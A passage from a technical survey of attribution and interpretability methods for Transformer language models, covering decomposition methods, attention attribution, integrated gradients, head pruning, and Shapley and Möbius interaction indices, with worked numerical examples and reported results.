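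In a test on film reviews, DecompX ranked words by importance better than ALTI and integrated gradients did. Modarressi and colleagues replaced growing shares of the highest-ranked words with BERT's mask token, so a better ranking should lower the classifier's accuracy more. Averaged over the different shares, accuracy was 40.8% with DecompX's ranking, 57.7% with ALTI's and 64.5% with that of integrated gradients. They also tested a stripped-down DecompX that differed from an older rollout-based method only in carrying vectors between layers, and it still ranked words better than the older method. That comparison is the most direct evidence that multiplying single numbers loses information. All of these tests used text classifiers built on BERT and a close relative.

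### Routes behind one prediction

For generative models, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, work backwards from one prediction and keep only the connections that matter. Every position in every layer is a node in a graph. Each attention link, MLP and residual connection is an edge that adds a vector $z$ to the node's total $y$. The method takes over ALTI's measure of an edge's importance:

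$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute entries. Dividing by the total proximity of all edges into the node gives shares. Suppose a node receives (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which sum to (3, 1). Their proximities are 3, 2 and 0, and their shares 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third vector worked against the total and gets no credit at all, although it changed the result.

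The algorithm starts from the last vector at the final position, keeps each incoming edge whose share exceeds a threshold such as 0.03, moves to the nodes at the other end, and repeats. Ferrando and Voita compared the remaining routes with circuits, which are sets of heads that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small by patching. Patching is the form of ablation that replaces a component's output with its output on a contrasting prompt. One such circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes contained most of the heads in that circuit, along with several others that were active on nearly every prompt. These other heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The analysis took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

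Skipping the contrasting prompt keeps the results from depending on the choice of contrast, which can matter a lot. Ferrando and Voita tested this on a second circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. When they used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast, the heads that compare years seemed no less important than before, presumably because the model still had to find a number above 01. When they used 00, the heads' importance fell. However, *The Same But Different* (2024), which applies both methods to multilingual models, notes that information flow routes tend to contain more generic components and form larger circuits.

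In Llama 2-7B, almost all the heads that draw mainly on the previous token were by far the most important in their layers. Ferrando and Voita also found that the first period in a text behaves oddly, in a way that recalls SEP. Through most layers, it receives almost nothing from attention or MLPs, and it plays a similar role for later positions to the marker that opens the text. This happens even when the period belongs to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

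### Crediting the weights as well as the values

The decompositions so far treat attention weights as constants, so they explain what information a head moved but not why it attended to those tokens. AttnLRP goes further by extending layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from one output number, such as a logit, and divides it backwards through the network so that, ideally, each layer's shares add up to that number. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of LRP for Transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLPs.

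Achtibat and colleagues give a rule for every operation. A linear layer divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one added. Activation functions and normalisation pass relevance back unchanged. Attention needs two further rules. Its output is a sum of products $a_j v_j$, and each product receives relevance in proportion to its size, then gives half to the weight $a_j$ and half to the value $v_j$. For the softmax, with $s_j$ for a score and $R$ for relevance,

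$$R(s_j) = s_j \Big( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_k R(a_k) \Big).$$

For example, if the earlier weights of 0.8 and 0.2 apply to values that are the single numbers 0.1 and 2, the head's output is 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48. If the output's relevance is also 0.48, the weights receive 0.04 and 0.20, and so do the values. Scores of 1.39 and 0 produce these weights. The first score's relevance is 1.39 × (0.04 − 0.8 × 0.24), or about −0.21, and the second's is 0. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would shift weight away from the second token, which has a much larger value.

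The softmax rule has two awkward features. First, 0.24 went in and −0.21 came out, so relevance is not conserved. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a bias term, because a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. Second, scores of 0 and −1.39 would produce exactly the same weights, and the head would behave identically, but the rule would then assign the −0.21 to the second token's score. Existing LRP rules for Transformers also break conservation by ignoring the encoding of token positions, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP*.

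AttnLRP's extra rules improved results on the removal test. With LLaMA 2-7B, it scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on next-word prediction. CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values, scored 1.72 and 7.85. AttnLRP needs only about one backward pass per explanation, and some methods for measuring joint effects build on it.

### One recursion for attention and MLPs

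AttnLRP has a separate rule for each operation. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, derive theirs from a form that attention and MLPs share. Both compute $\phi(S)\,U$, in which scores $S$ pass through a function $\phi$ and select among stored or computed values $U$:

| | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to select from | Source positions | Hidden units |
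| Scores $S$ | Query-key products | Input times first weight matrix |
| Function $\phi$ | Softmax | Activation function |
| Values $U$ | Value vectors | Rows of second weight matrix |

Their method, UNPACK, begins with the direct contribution of each head, MLP and embedding to the target token's logit. It then divides each component's credit in two stages. The first stage divides it among the entries in proportion to $\phi(S)_i \langle U_i, d \rangle$, which measures how far entry $i$'s weighted value points in the direction $d$. For the components nearest the output, $d$ is the direction that raises the target logit. For those farther from the output, it is the vector that the attention layer or MLP wrote.

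The second stage passes each entry's share to the earlier components that built it. An MLP unit's share goes to the components that contributed to its score. For a head, UNPACK divides the share equally among the key, the query and the value. The key and value parts continue at the source position, and the query part continues at the current position. The same two stages then apply to each earlier component until all remaining credit has reached the input embeddings. Adding up the credit at each position gives that token's attribution, and the separate paths show which heads and MLPs the credit passed through, and by which branch.

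Dividing by a sum of signed contributions can produce very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4, their sum is 1, and their shares would be 5 and −4 times the credit being divided. Over many layers, the credit explodes. Chen and colleagues never let the divisor fall below 0.8 times the sum of absolute contributions, here 7.2, which gives shares of 0.69 and −0.56. Most of the credit in this example disappears, so the token attributions need not add up to the logit. Without any floor, however, the rankings were no better than chance, while floors of at least 0.2 times the absolute sum worked about equally well in a small test on 15 prompts.

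Using direction in the first stage also matters. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight alone, the marker at the start of the text became the highest-ranked token on 32% of the prompts about Mary and John. This never happened when they included direction. The problem is the same as the one with SEP, and the remedy is similar.

To compare token rankings, they used a version of Achtibat and colleagues' removal test on GPT-2 small. They took 300 sentences for which the model predicted a content word with a probability of at least 0.1, set the input embeddings to zero one after another, and recorded that word's probability.

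| Method | Area between curves | Sentences with positive area (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99 |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99 |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91 |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49 |

UNPACK and Information Flow Routes are nearly tied. Since Information Flow Routes has no signs and doesn't use queries or keys, the test provides little evidence that tracing queries and keys improves a ranking of tokens. The results also depend heavily on the number being explained. For all methods that take a target, this was the word's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. With the raw logit, which is around −100 in GPT-2, AttnLRP's ranking gave a positive area for only 6% of sentences.

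Signs matter more in a second test, on the repeated name. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" activates heads that suppress "John" as an answer, so it should get less credit for predicting "John" than a name would through simple copying. Chen and colleagues measured the copying credit on control sentences with three different names, and the credit the same position gets for predicting an unrelated name. Their index is 0 if the second "John" keeps the full copying credit and 1 if suppression reduces its credit to the unrelated-name level. UNPACK scored 1.09, AttnLRP 0.89 and CP-LRP 0.67. The index is undefined for Information Flow Routes, which gives a position the same credit whatever the target word is. No one knows the correct value, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that a higher one is better.

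Unlike token rankings, the paths can show how one head affects another. Patching experiments had shown that the suppressing heads act on the heads that copy names by changing their queries. Among attention heads from the second layer upwards, UNPACK ranked a suppressing head first for the query branch but only tenth for the key branch. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strengths UNPACK assigns to connections also predicted how much damage ablation would do. Within a layer, the rank correlation averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for connections into attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for connections into MLPs.

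Chen and colleagues had to leave first-layer heads out of the query and key rankings because these heads receive high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. They interpret the heads as a constant background and stress that a large contribution need not be causally necessary. They could recognise this background only by comparing the prompts with the three-name controls. They had no suitable control for the task about years, so they could not separate the background from task-specific contributions there.

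## Crediting attention links for a prediction

Decomposition methods such as DecompX and UNPACK divide up what a model computed in a single run. Another approach is to vary the attention weights and record how the prediction changes. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) does this for every attention link, which is the weight one position gives another in a particular head. It increases the weights from zero to their actual values and scores each link by how much it contributed to the prediction along the way. The calculation comes from integrated gradients, a general attribution method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

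### Integrated gradients

A gradient is a poor measure of credit where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attribution gives $x$ no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input $x$:

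$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The attributions for all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path, and if the sum of the resulting attributions is far from this difference, it needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

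Sundararajan et al. (2017) justified integrated gradients mainly by axioms, because they could think of no experiment that separated the effects of unnatural inputs, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. One axiom requires that two networks which compute the same function get the same attributions, and relevance propagation violates it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. They give four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

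Even with axioms, people can disagree about how to share credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller everywhere along the path from the baseline. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could be switched on gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. They also acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs.

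### Scoring the links in a layer

Hao and colleagues adapted the method to interactions by changing what counts as an input. They hold the text fixed and treat one layer's attention weights as the input to the rest of the model. Let $A$ stand for the attention tables of all heads in that layer, $A_h$ for the table of head $h$, and $F(A)$ for the model's output, such as the probability of a class. The scores for head $h$ are

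$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{A_h}{m} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(\frac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_h},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The result is a table of the same shape as $A_h$, with one signed number for every link. When $\alpha$ is 0, attention in that layer moves nothing, although the residual stream and the MLP still operate. When $\alpha$ is 1, the layer runs normally. Hao and colleagues used $m = 20$ steps, and for a text of 128 tokens the whole calculation took about a second on one GPU. By completeness, all the scores in a layer together equal the difference between the actual output and the output with that layer's attention switched off.

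Norm-based analysis measures a link by the length of the vector it moves, regardless of what later components do with that vector. Here the gradient passes back through every later component, so a link scores highly only if the vector it moves affects the model's output. A link that works against the prediction can get a negative score.

Most of the paper's examples come from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair that BERT classified as a contradiction, a head gave large weights to links with SEP, but these links had very low scores. The highest scores went to links between "don't" in the premise and "I know" in the hypothesis.

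### Growing an attribution tree

A text still produces 144 tables of scores in BERT. To condense them into one diagram, Hao and colleagues build an attribution tree:

1. In each layer, add up the scores over the 12 heads. This gives one number $a^l_{ij}$ for the link through which position $i$ takes content from position $j$ in layer $l$.
2. Keep only links that score above 0.4 of the layer's maximum. In the last layer the threshold is 0, because almost all links between CLS and other tokens have positive scores there.
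3. Choose as the top node the token whose links to other tokens have the largest total score across all layers.
4. Work down from the second-to-last layer to the first. Whenever a token in the tree has a kept link to a token outside it, add the link and the new token.
5. Connect the tokens in the tree to CLS.

The procedure is a greedy heuristic for the harder problem of maximising the total score of the chosen links minus a penalty for each one.

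One of the trees explains an MNLI pair that BERT correctly classified as entailment. In the lower part of the tree, most links stay within a single sentence and gather information at "supplement" in one and at "extra" in the other. "Supplement" then receives information from its own sentence and from "add something extra" in the other sentence, and all of this information finally goes to CLS. This suggests that BERT classified the pair by matching two phrases with similar meanings. In other trees for MNLI pairs, links are mostly short in the first two layers and much longer in the top three, which is consistent with BERT processing each sentence before comparing the two.

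The diagram looks more orderly than the evidence behind it. Each token can join only once, so the algorithm produces a hierarchy from any set of scores. If a word supplies content to two others, the main part of the tree shows only the first link the algorithm processes. The diagram also labels positions in the upper layers with their input words, although most of the content there comes from other tokens. The link between "supplement" and "extra" may therefore carry information about much of either sentence.

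### Results on BERT

To check that the scores identify important heads, Hao and colleagues removed heads from every layer in order of their scores for the correct label. Removing just the two highest-scoring heads in each layer made accuracy fall sharply, while keeping only those two gave an accuracy of nearly 97%. Choosing heads by their average attention weight had a much weaker effect, whether those heads were removed or kept. The 97% figure calls for some caution because it is higher than the intact model's best result for any class in the paper's four datasets, which was 92.8%. Choosing heads by their scores for the correct label probably gave the model some information about the answer.

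A second test compared different ways of pruning, which means removing heads permanently to make a model smaller. Hao and colleagues scored each head by its highest-scoring link, averaged over 200 held-out examples. The main rival was a method from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They multiply the output of head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$, which is normally 1, and measure how sensitive the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to it:

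$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \sum_{i,j} A_{h,ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,ij}} \right|.$$

The second form follows because a head's output is proportional to its attention weights. It shows that both methods multiply these weights by gradients. However, Michel and colleagues use the gradient only at the actual weights (a first-order Taylor approximation) and add up all the links in a head.

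The two methods performed about equally well over much of the range. With only 10% of heads left on MNLI, keeping heads by attribution score gave about 60% accuracy and keeping them by Taylor score gave about 40%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three answers. The integral may not be the cause of this gap, because the methods also differ in whether they take the maximum or the sum over links, and in whether they explain the correct label's probability or the loss.

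Many of the heads in either ranking are redundant. Michel and colleagues found that BERT could lose up to 40% of its heads without a noticeable drop in accuracy. Removing the 96 encoder heads of a translation Transformer one at a time made a statistically significant difference in only eight cases, and in four of those the translations improved.

Hao and colleagues also compared head scores across datasets. The important heads were much the same for MNLI, a smaller entailment dataset and a paraphrase recognition dataset, but different for a dataset of film review sentiment. They concluded that similar tasks rely on the same subset of heads. However, the first three datasets have two sentences per input and the sentiment dataset has one, so the input format may explain part of the similarity.

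Hao and colleagues also used high-scoring links to mislead the model. They searched 3,000 examples for the links with the highest scores and inserted the linked words into other texts, at the same relative positions. For example, they took "floods" with "ice" and "Iowa" with "Florida" from a sentence pair labelled as a contradiction. Adding these words to other pairs changed predictions from neutral or entailment to contradiction. The most effective insertion, "with" and "math" added to the hypothesis, lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 82.87% to 0.80%. The effect was smaller on negative film reviews, where the best insertion lowered accuracy from 91.82% to 72.20%.

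Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-reliance on word matching. In their view, BERT tends to predict entailment only when the words of the hypothesis have counterparts in the premise, and "math" has none. This is plausible, but the experiment has no control with random inserted words. Any unrelated word might lower accuracy substantially, whether or not its links had high scores. An inserted word can also change the right answer, because a premise that never mentions mathematics may not entail a hypothesis that does. Some of the other insertions contain "not", "never" or "nothing", which can change it too. The result shows that the model's predictions are easy to change, but it is weaker evidence that the scores identify the patterns the model depends on.

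### Attention the model never produces

Hao and colleagues compute integrated gradients along a path that passes through attention tables no text could produce. Halfway along the path, a row of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has become 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which sum to 0.5 instead of 1. Because a head's output is proportional to its weights, this amounts to running the model with the layer's attention output at half strength. With 20 steps, 19 of the gradients come from runs with reduced attention output, and only the last comes from the model as it normally runs. Each link's gradient also measures the effect of raising its weight alone, but a real head can raise one weight only by lowering others.

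Two later methods avoid the problem by integrating over a quantity computed before the softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) varies the attention scores, so the weights still sum to one at every step. This method explains why a head attends to a token, but not how that attention affected the prediction.

In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) vary the token vectors that enter a BERT layer and recompute the attention weights at each step. They credit each incoming token for the change in each outgoing vector. To test different baselines, they calculate contributions separately for attention and the MLP, combine them, and compare the result with contributions calculated for the whole layer at once. The choice of baseline for attention mattered most. Agreement was best when the baseline replaced every token's vector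 with a copy of the receiving token's vector, rather than with zeros. With this baseline, the receiving token's vector never changes from step to step, so its calculated contribution to itself is always zero, and Suzuki and colleagues have to estimate it another way.

### Links that work only together

Replacing the path would not remove a second limitation, which is that each link gets a single number. Suppose two links in the same layer have weights $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, and the output is $F = ab = 0.4$. Along the path, the weights are $0.8\alpha$ and $0.5\alpha$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is the current value of $b$, so

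$$\mathrm{Attr}_a = 0.8 \int_0^1 0.5\alpha \, d\alpha = 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2,$$

and the same calculation for $b$ also gives 0.2. (The 20-step approximation gives 0.21 for each, because it takes the gradient at the end of every step.) The scores add up correctly to 0.4, but they look exactly like those of a model in which the links act independently:

| | $F = ab$ | $F = 0.25a + 0.4b$ |
|---|---|---|
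| Output with both links | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score of each link | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output with either link removed | 0 | 0.2 |

In the first model neither link does anything alone, and the whole output is a joint effect. Self-attention attribution splits this effect equally and leaves no trace of it. The word "interaction" in the paper's title therefore refers to information transfer between two tokens that mattered for the prediction. (Integrated Hessians, a related method that uses second derivatives, gives joint effects a separate number.)

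Links in different layers cause a further problem. Suppose that $a$ carries a word to an intermediate position, and $b$, one layer later, carries it on to CLS. If $b$ does not itself depend on $a$, the output is again $ab$. Hao and colleagues score one layer at a time, so $b$ stays at 0.5 while $a$ grows from zero to 0.8, giving $a$ a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Link $b$ also gets 0.4. The two scores total twice the output because each layer receives full credit for a route that needs both. Scores from different layers are therefore not shares of one total, although the tree algorithm adds them across layers to choose its top node.

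### How often the sign is wrong

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked whether the token that an explanation ranks highest pushes the prediction in the direction the explanation indicates. They removed or masked that token and recorded a violation if the model's confidence moved the wrong way. They tested a simpler relative of self-attention attribution that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient at the actual weights, instead of integrating gradients along a path.

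| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight times sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Raw attention weights often fail as a measure of credit because they are never negative. In a review that praises the service but complains about "horrible garbage", treating them as credit counts both parts as supporting the prediction. Using the sign of the gradient removes only part of the error, so the gradient's size matters too.

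These low violation rates may not hold for BERT. Liu and colleagues tested two Transformers that combine text and images, and found that the multiplied scores did worse on them than on simpler attention models. When they added layers to the simpler models, violations also became more common with almost every method.

### Later uses and replacements

Other methods now commonly use attention weights multiplied by their gradients. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the positive products, averages them over heads and uses them as pipe capacities in an attention-flow calculation like Abnar and Zuidema's. Several later methods are designed for generated text, including two described in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026). HETA combines attention and value vectors with second derivatives and the effect of masking tokens, while FlashTrace traces credit back through the text the model generated before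 its answer.

Guo and Sheridan (2026) argue in *Greedy-Gnorm* that importance scores calculated only once become outdated during pruning, because removing one head changes the importance of the others. They recalculate the scores after every removal, using the size of the gradients of each head's query, key and value matrices. With about 20% of its heads left, a BERT classifier was 90.08% accurate, down from 96.82% before pruning. Guo and Sheridan compared their method with random removal and with attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, but not with attribution scores. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines entropy with the Taylor score. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the loss rises when each head is masked, without using gradients.

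Another group of methods learns how to turn attention into attributions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that some heads are much better guides than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football report, one head attended to the three field-goal distances while others attended to apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, gives every head a fixed coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a source $s$, which may be a token or a sentence, by

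$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar a^{\,\ell h}_s,$$

where $\bar a^{\,\ell h}_s$ is the attention that the generated words give to the source in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, averaged over those words. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide random halves of the tokens in 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and fit the scores to the resulting changes in the probability of the answer. This costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one run. On three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effect of removing sources better than gradients or average attention did. It was about as accurate as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each text.

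AT2 is tied more closely to the model's behaviour than raw attention is, because it is trained on measured effects. However, it scores sources rather than links, so it does not show which tokens exchanged information. It also predicts the effect of removing several tokens by adding their scores, so it misses joint effects like the one in $F = ab$.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people would mark as justifying the correct label. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers, which are the attention between the token and CLS in both directions in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. For two of the three tasks, a language model rather than people supplied most of the training labels, but people labelled the test data. ExpNet matched human choices better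 than 12 established methods, with F1 scores of 0.398 to 0.473, compared with 0.287 to 0.345 for integrated gradients.

These results measure plausibility, so if BERT relied on a misleading word that people ignore, ExpNet would score better by leaving the word out. The comparison with the 12 other methods is also shaky for one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, because marking words at random scored 0.387 and beat all of them.

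*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent competitor to integrated gradients, learns a score for each head, MLP or connection between them by intervening on the model. The scores start at zero. At every training step, the method keeps a random number of the highest-scoring components unchanged and mixes the others with their values from a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. After one step, the scores are on average equivalent to a version of integrated gradients, so further training in effect corrects them.

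On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a chosen subset of components preserves a model's behaviour, the method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up averaged 1.95. It also beat integrated gradients and AttnLRP in Arora and colleagues' comparison. They point out that the benchmark's main score gives a value of 1 to a subset that exactly reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer, but a higher value to one that exaggerates the preference. They therefore added a second measure, based on how often small subsets still favour the right answer, and their method did well on that too. Unlike Hao and colleagues' self-attention attribution, which explains a single prediction, the method needs many pairs of contrasting prompts and finds the components that matter for a task as a whole.

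## Measuring joint effects by masking combinations of tokens

Researchers cannot separate joint effects from independent ones using a single score per token or link. Instead, they can hide tokens in different combinations and record the output each time, as in the four runs that measured the joint effect of "not" and "good". The number of combinations doubles with each extra token, so three tokens need eight runs and ten need 1,024.

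Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are visible. Most calculations with these outputs come from cooperative game theory, where $v(S)$ is what a group of players earns together and the problem is how to divide the total.

### A coefficient for every combination

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "never fails to impress", with "to" always visible. Writing N, F and I for the other three words, its (invented) scores are:

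| Visible words | none | N | F | I | NF | NI | FI | NFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

The Möbius coefficient of a set, which game theorists call its Harsanyi dividend, is the part of its score that smaller sets do not account for:

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For a pair, this is the familiar joint effect, measured with every other token hidden. "Never" and "fails" get 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4. For all three words the sum has eight terms:

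$$4 - 1 - (-1) - (-1) + (-1) + (-2) + 2 - 0 = 4.$$

The full list of coefficients is −1 for N, −2 for F, 2 for I, 4 for NF, −2 for NI, −1 for FI and 4 for NFI. The score of any set is the sum of the coefficients of that set and all its subsets. "Never fails", for instance, scores −1 − 2 + 4 = 1. The coefficients for single words and pairs add up to 0, and the whole phrase scores 4 points more than that.

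The order of a set is the number of tokens in it. For ten tokens, a full list of coefficients has 1,023 entries, not counting the empty set. Several indices shorten this list by incorporating higher-order coefficients into lower-order ones, each in a different way.

### Shapley values and interaction indices

The Shapley value gives each token one number. Add the tokens one at a time in a random order, record how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. The result is the same as dividing every Möbius coefficient equally among the tokens in its set:

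$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{|S|}.$$

"Never" gets −1 + 4/2 − 2/2 + 4/3 ≈ 1.33, "fails" gets about 0.83, and "impress" gets about 1.83. These add up to 4, as they should. "Never" and "fails" each lower the score when they appear alone, but here they look positive because their shares of the joint effects outweigh their own negative coefficients.

The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that satisfies four axioms. The attributions must add up to the difference between the full and the fully masked output (efficiency), interchangeable tokens must get equal attributions, a token that never affects the output must get zero, and the attributions for a sum of two functions must be the sums of their attributions. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that the natural extensions of these axioms no longer determine a unique rule when pairs and larger sets of tokens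 also get attributions. Each interaction index therefore needs a further requirement, and the choice of requirement affects the results.

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's joint effect over the possible sets of other visible tokens. For "never" and "fails", the joint effect is 4 when "impress" is hidden and 4 − (−1) − (−1) + 2 = 8 when it is visible. The index treats the pair as a single unit added at a random point in the order of tokens, so "impress" is already visible half the time, and the average is 6.

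Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep the two words separate in the random order. "Impress" comes before both of them in only a third of the orders, so the Shapley-Taylor index for the pair is ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 8 ≈ 5.33. The user of this index first chooses a maximum order $k$, here 2. Sets smaller than $k$ keep their own Möbius coefficients, and sets of exactly $k$ tokens absorb everything of higher order. In terms of Möbius coefficients, the two indices are

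$$\text{Shapley interaction}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}, \qquad \text{Shapley-Taylor}_k(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}} \;\text{ if } |S| = k.$$

The Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor give NF different values only because of the three-word coefficient of 4. The Shapley interaction index adds half of that coefficient to each of the three pairs, for a total of 6, while Shapley-Taylor adds a third to each pair, for a total of exactly 4.

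Faith-Shap builds on a different property of the Shapley value, that it gives the best additive approximation to $v$ under a certain weighting of the masked inputs. Tsai and colleagues add terms for pairs or larger sets of tokens, up to a chosen order, and require the approximation to be exact for the fully masked and the full input. With three tokens and a maximum order of 2, the six partly masked inputs have equal weight, and the best fit adds half of the three-token coefficient to each pair's coefficient and subtracts a sixth of it from each single token's.

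| | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | −1 | 1.33 | −1 | −1.67 |
| F | −2 | 0.83 | −2 | −2.67 |
| I | 2 | 1.83 | 2 | 1.33 |
| NF | 4 | 6 | 5.33 | 6 |
| NI | −2 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| FI | −1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| NFI | 4 | | | |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

The Möbius coefficient for "fails" and "impress" is negative while the three other numbers are positive, because the pair's joint effect is −1 when "never" is hidden and 3 when it is visible. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs because it does not satisfy efficiency. Its values here add up to 11, although the phrase scores 4. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor favours sets of the maximum order. When its values are used to predict the scores of the partly masked phrases,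 the predictions are correct for single words but 1.33 too high for every pair. Faith-Shap's predictions are off by 0.67 for all six phrases, but its total squared error is half as large.

These numbers measure the interaction between "never" and "fails" in different ways, and none is the true value. The Möbius coefficient gives the joint effect of the two words when all other tokens are masked, while Faith-Shap is better for finding a short formula that predicts masked outputs. A pair score is hard to interpret without the name of the index and, for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, the maximum order.

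### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and his colleagues have studied Möbius coefficients extensively. They keep the individual coefficients instead of folding the higher orders into pairs, and they argue that only a few coefficients matter. They usually take the log-odds of one token or class, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, as the output.

In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) call a Möbius coefficient an AND interaction because it contributes to the output only when every token in its set is visible. Their example is "raining cats and dogs", where hiding any of the four words removes the effect that pushes the model towards "heavy rain".

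An OR interaction contributes when at least one token in its set is visible:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T),$$

where $N$ is now the set of all tokens. In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either adjective may be enough to make the verdict negative. Suppose the score is −2 if at least one of them is visible and 0 otherwise. Describing this with AND interactions takes three coefficients, −2 for each word and +2 for the pair. A single OR interaction of −2 does the same job.

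By the programme's matching theorem, these coefficients reproduce the model's output on every masked version of the input. For AND interactions alone, this is the same fact that recovered the score of "never fails". With $n$ tokens there are $2^n$ masked inputs and $2^n$ coefficients (counting the one for the empty set), so the match is exact for any function, including a table of random numbers. The coefficients therefore lose no information about the masked outputs, but the match can't be evidence that a model reasons in terms of these combinations, because it would also hold for a model that didn't.

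### Why only a few interactions may matter

A claim that does depend on the model is that most coefficients are close to zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove a version of it under three conditions:

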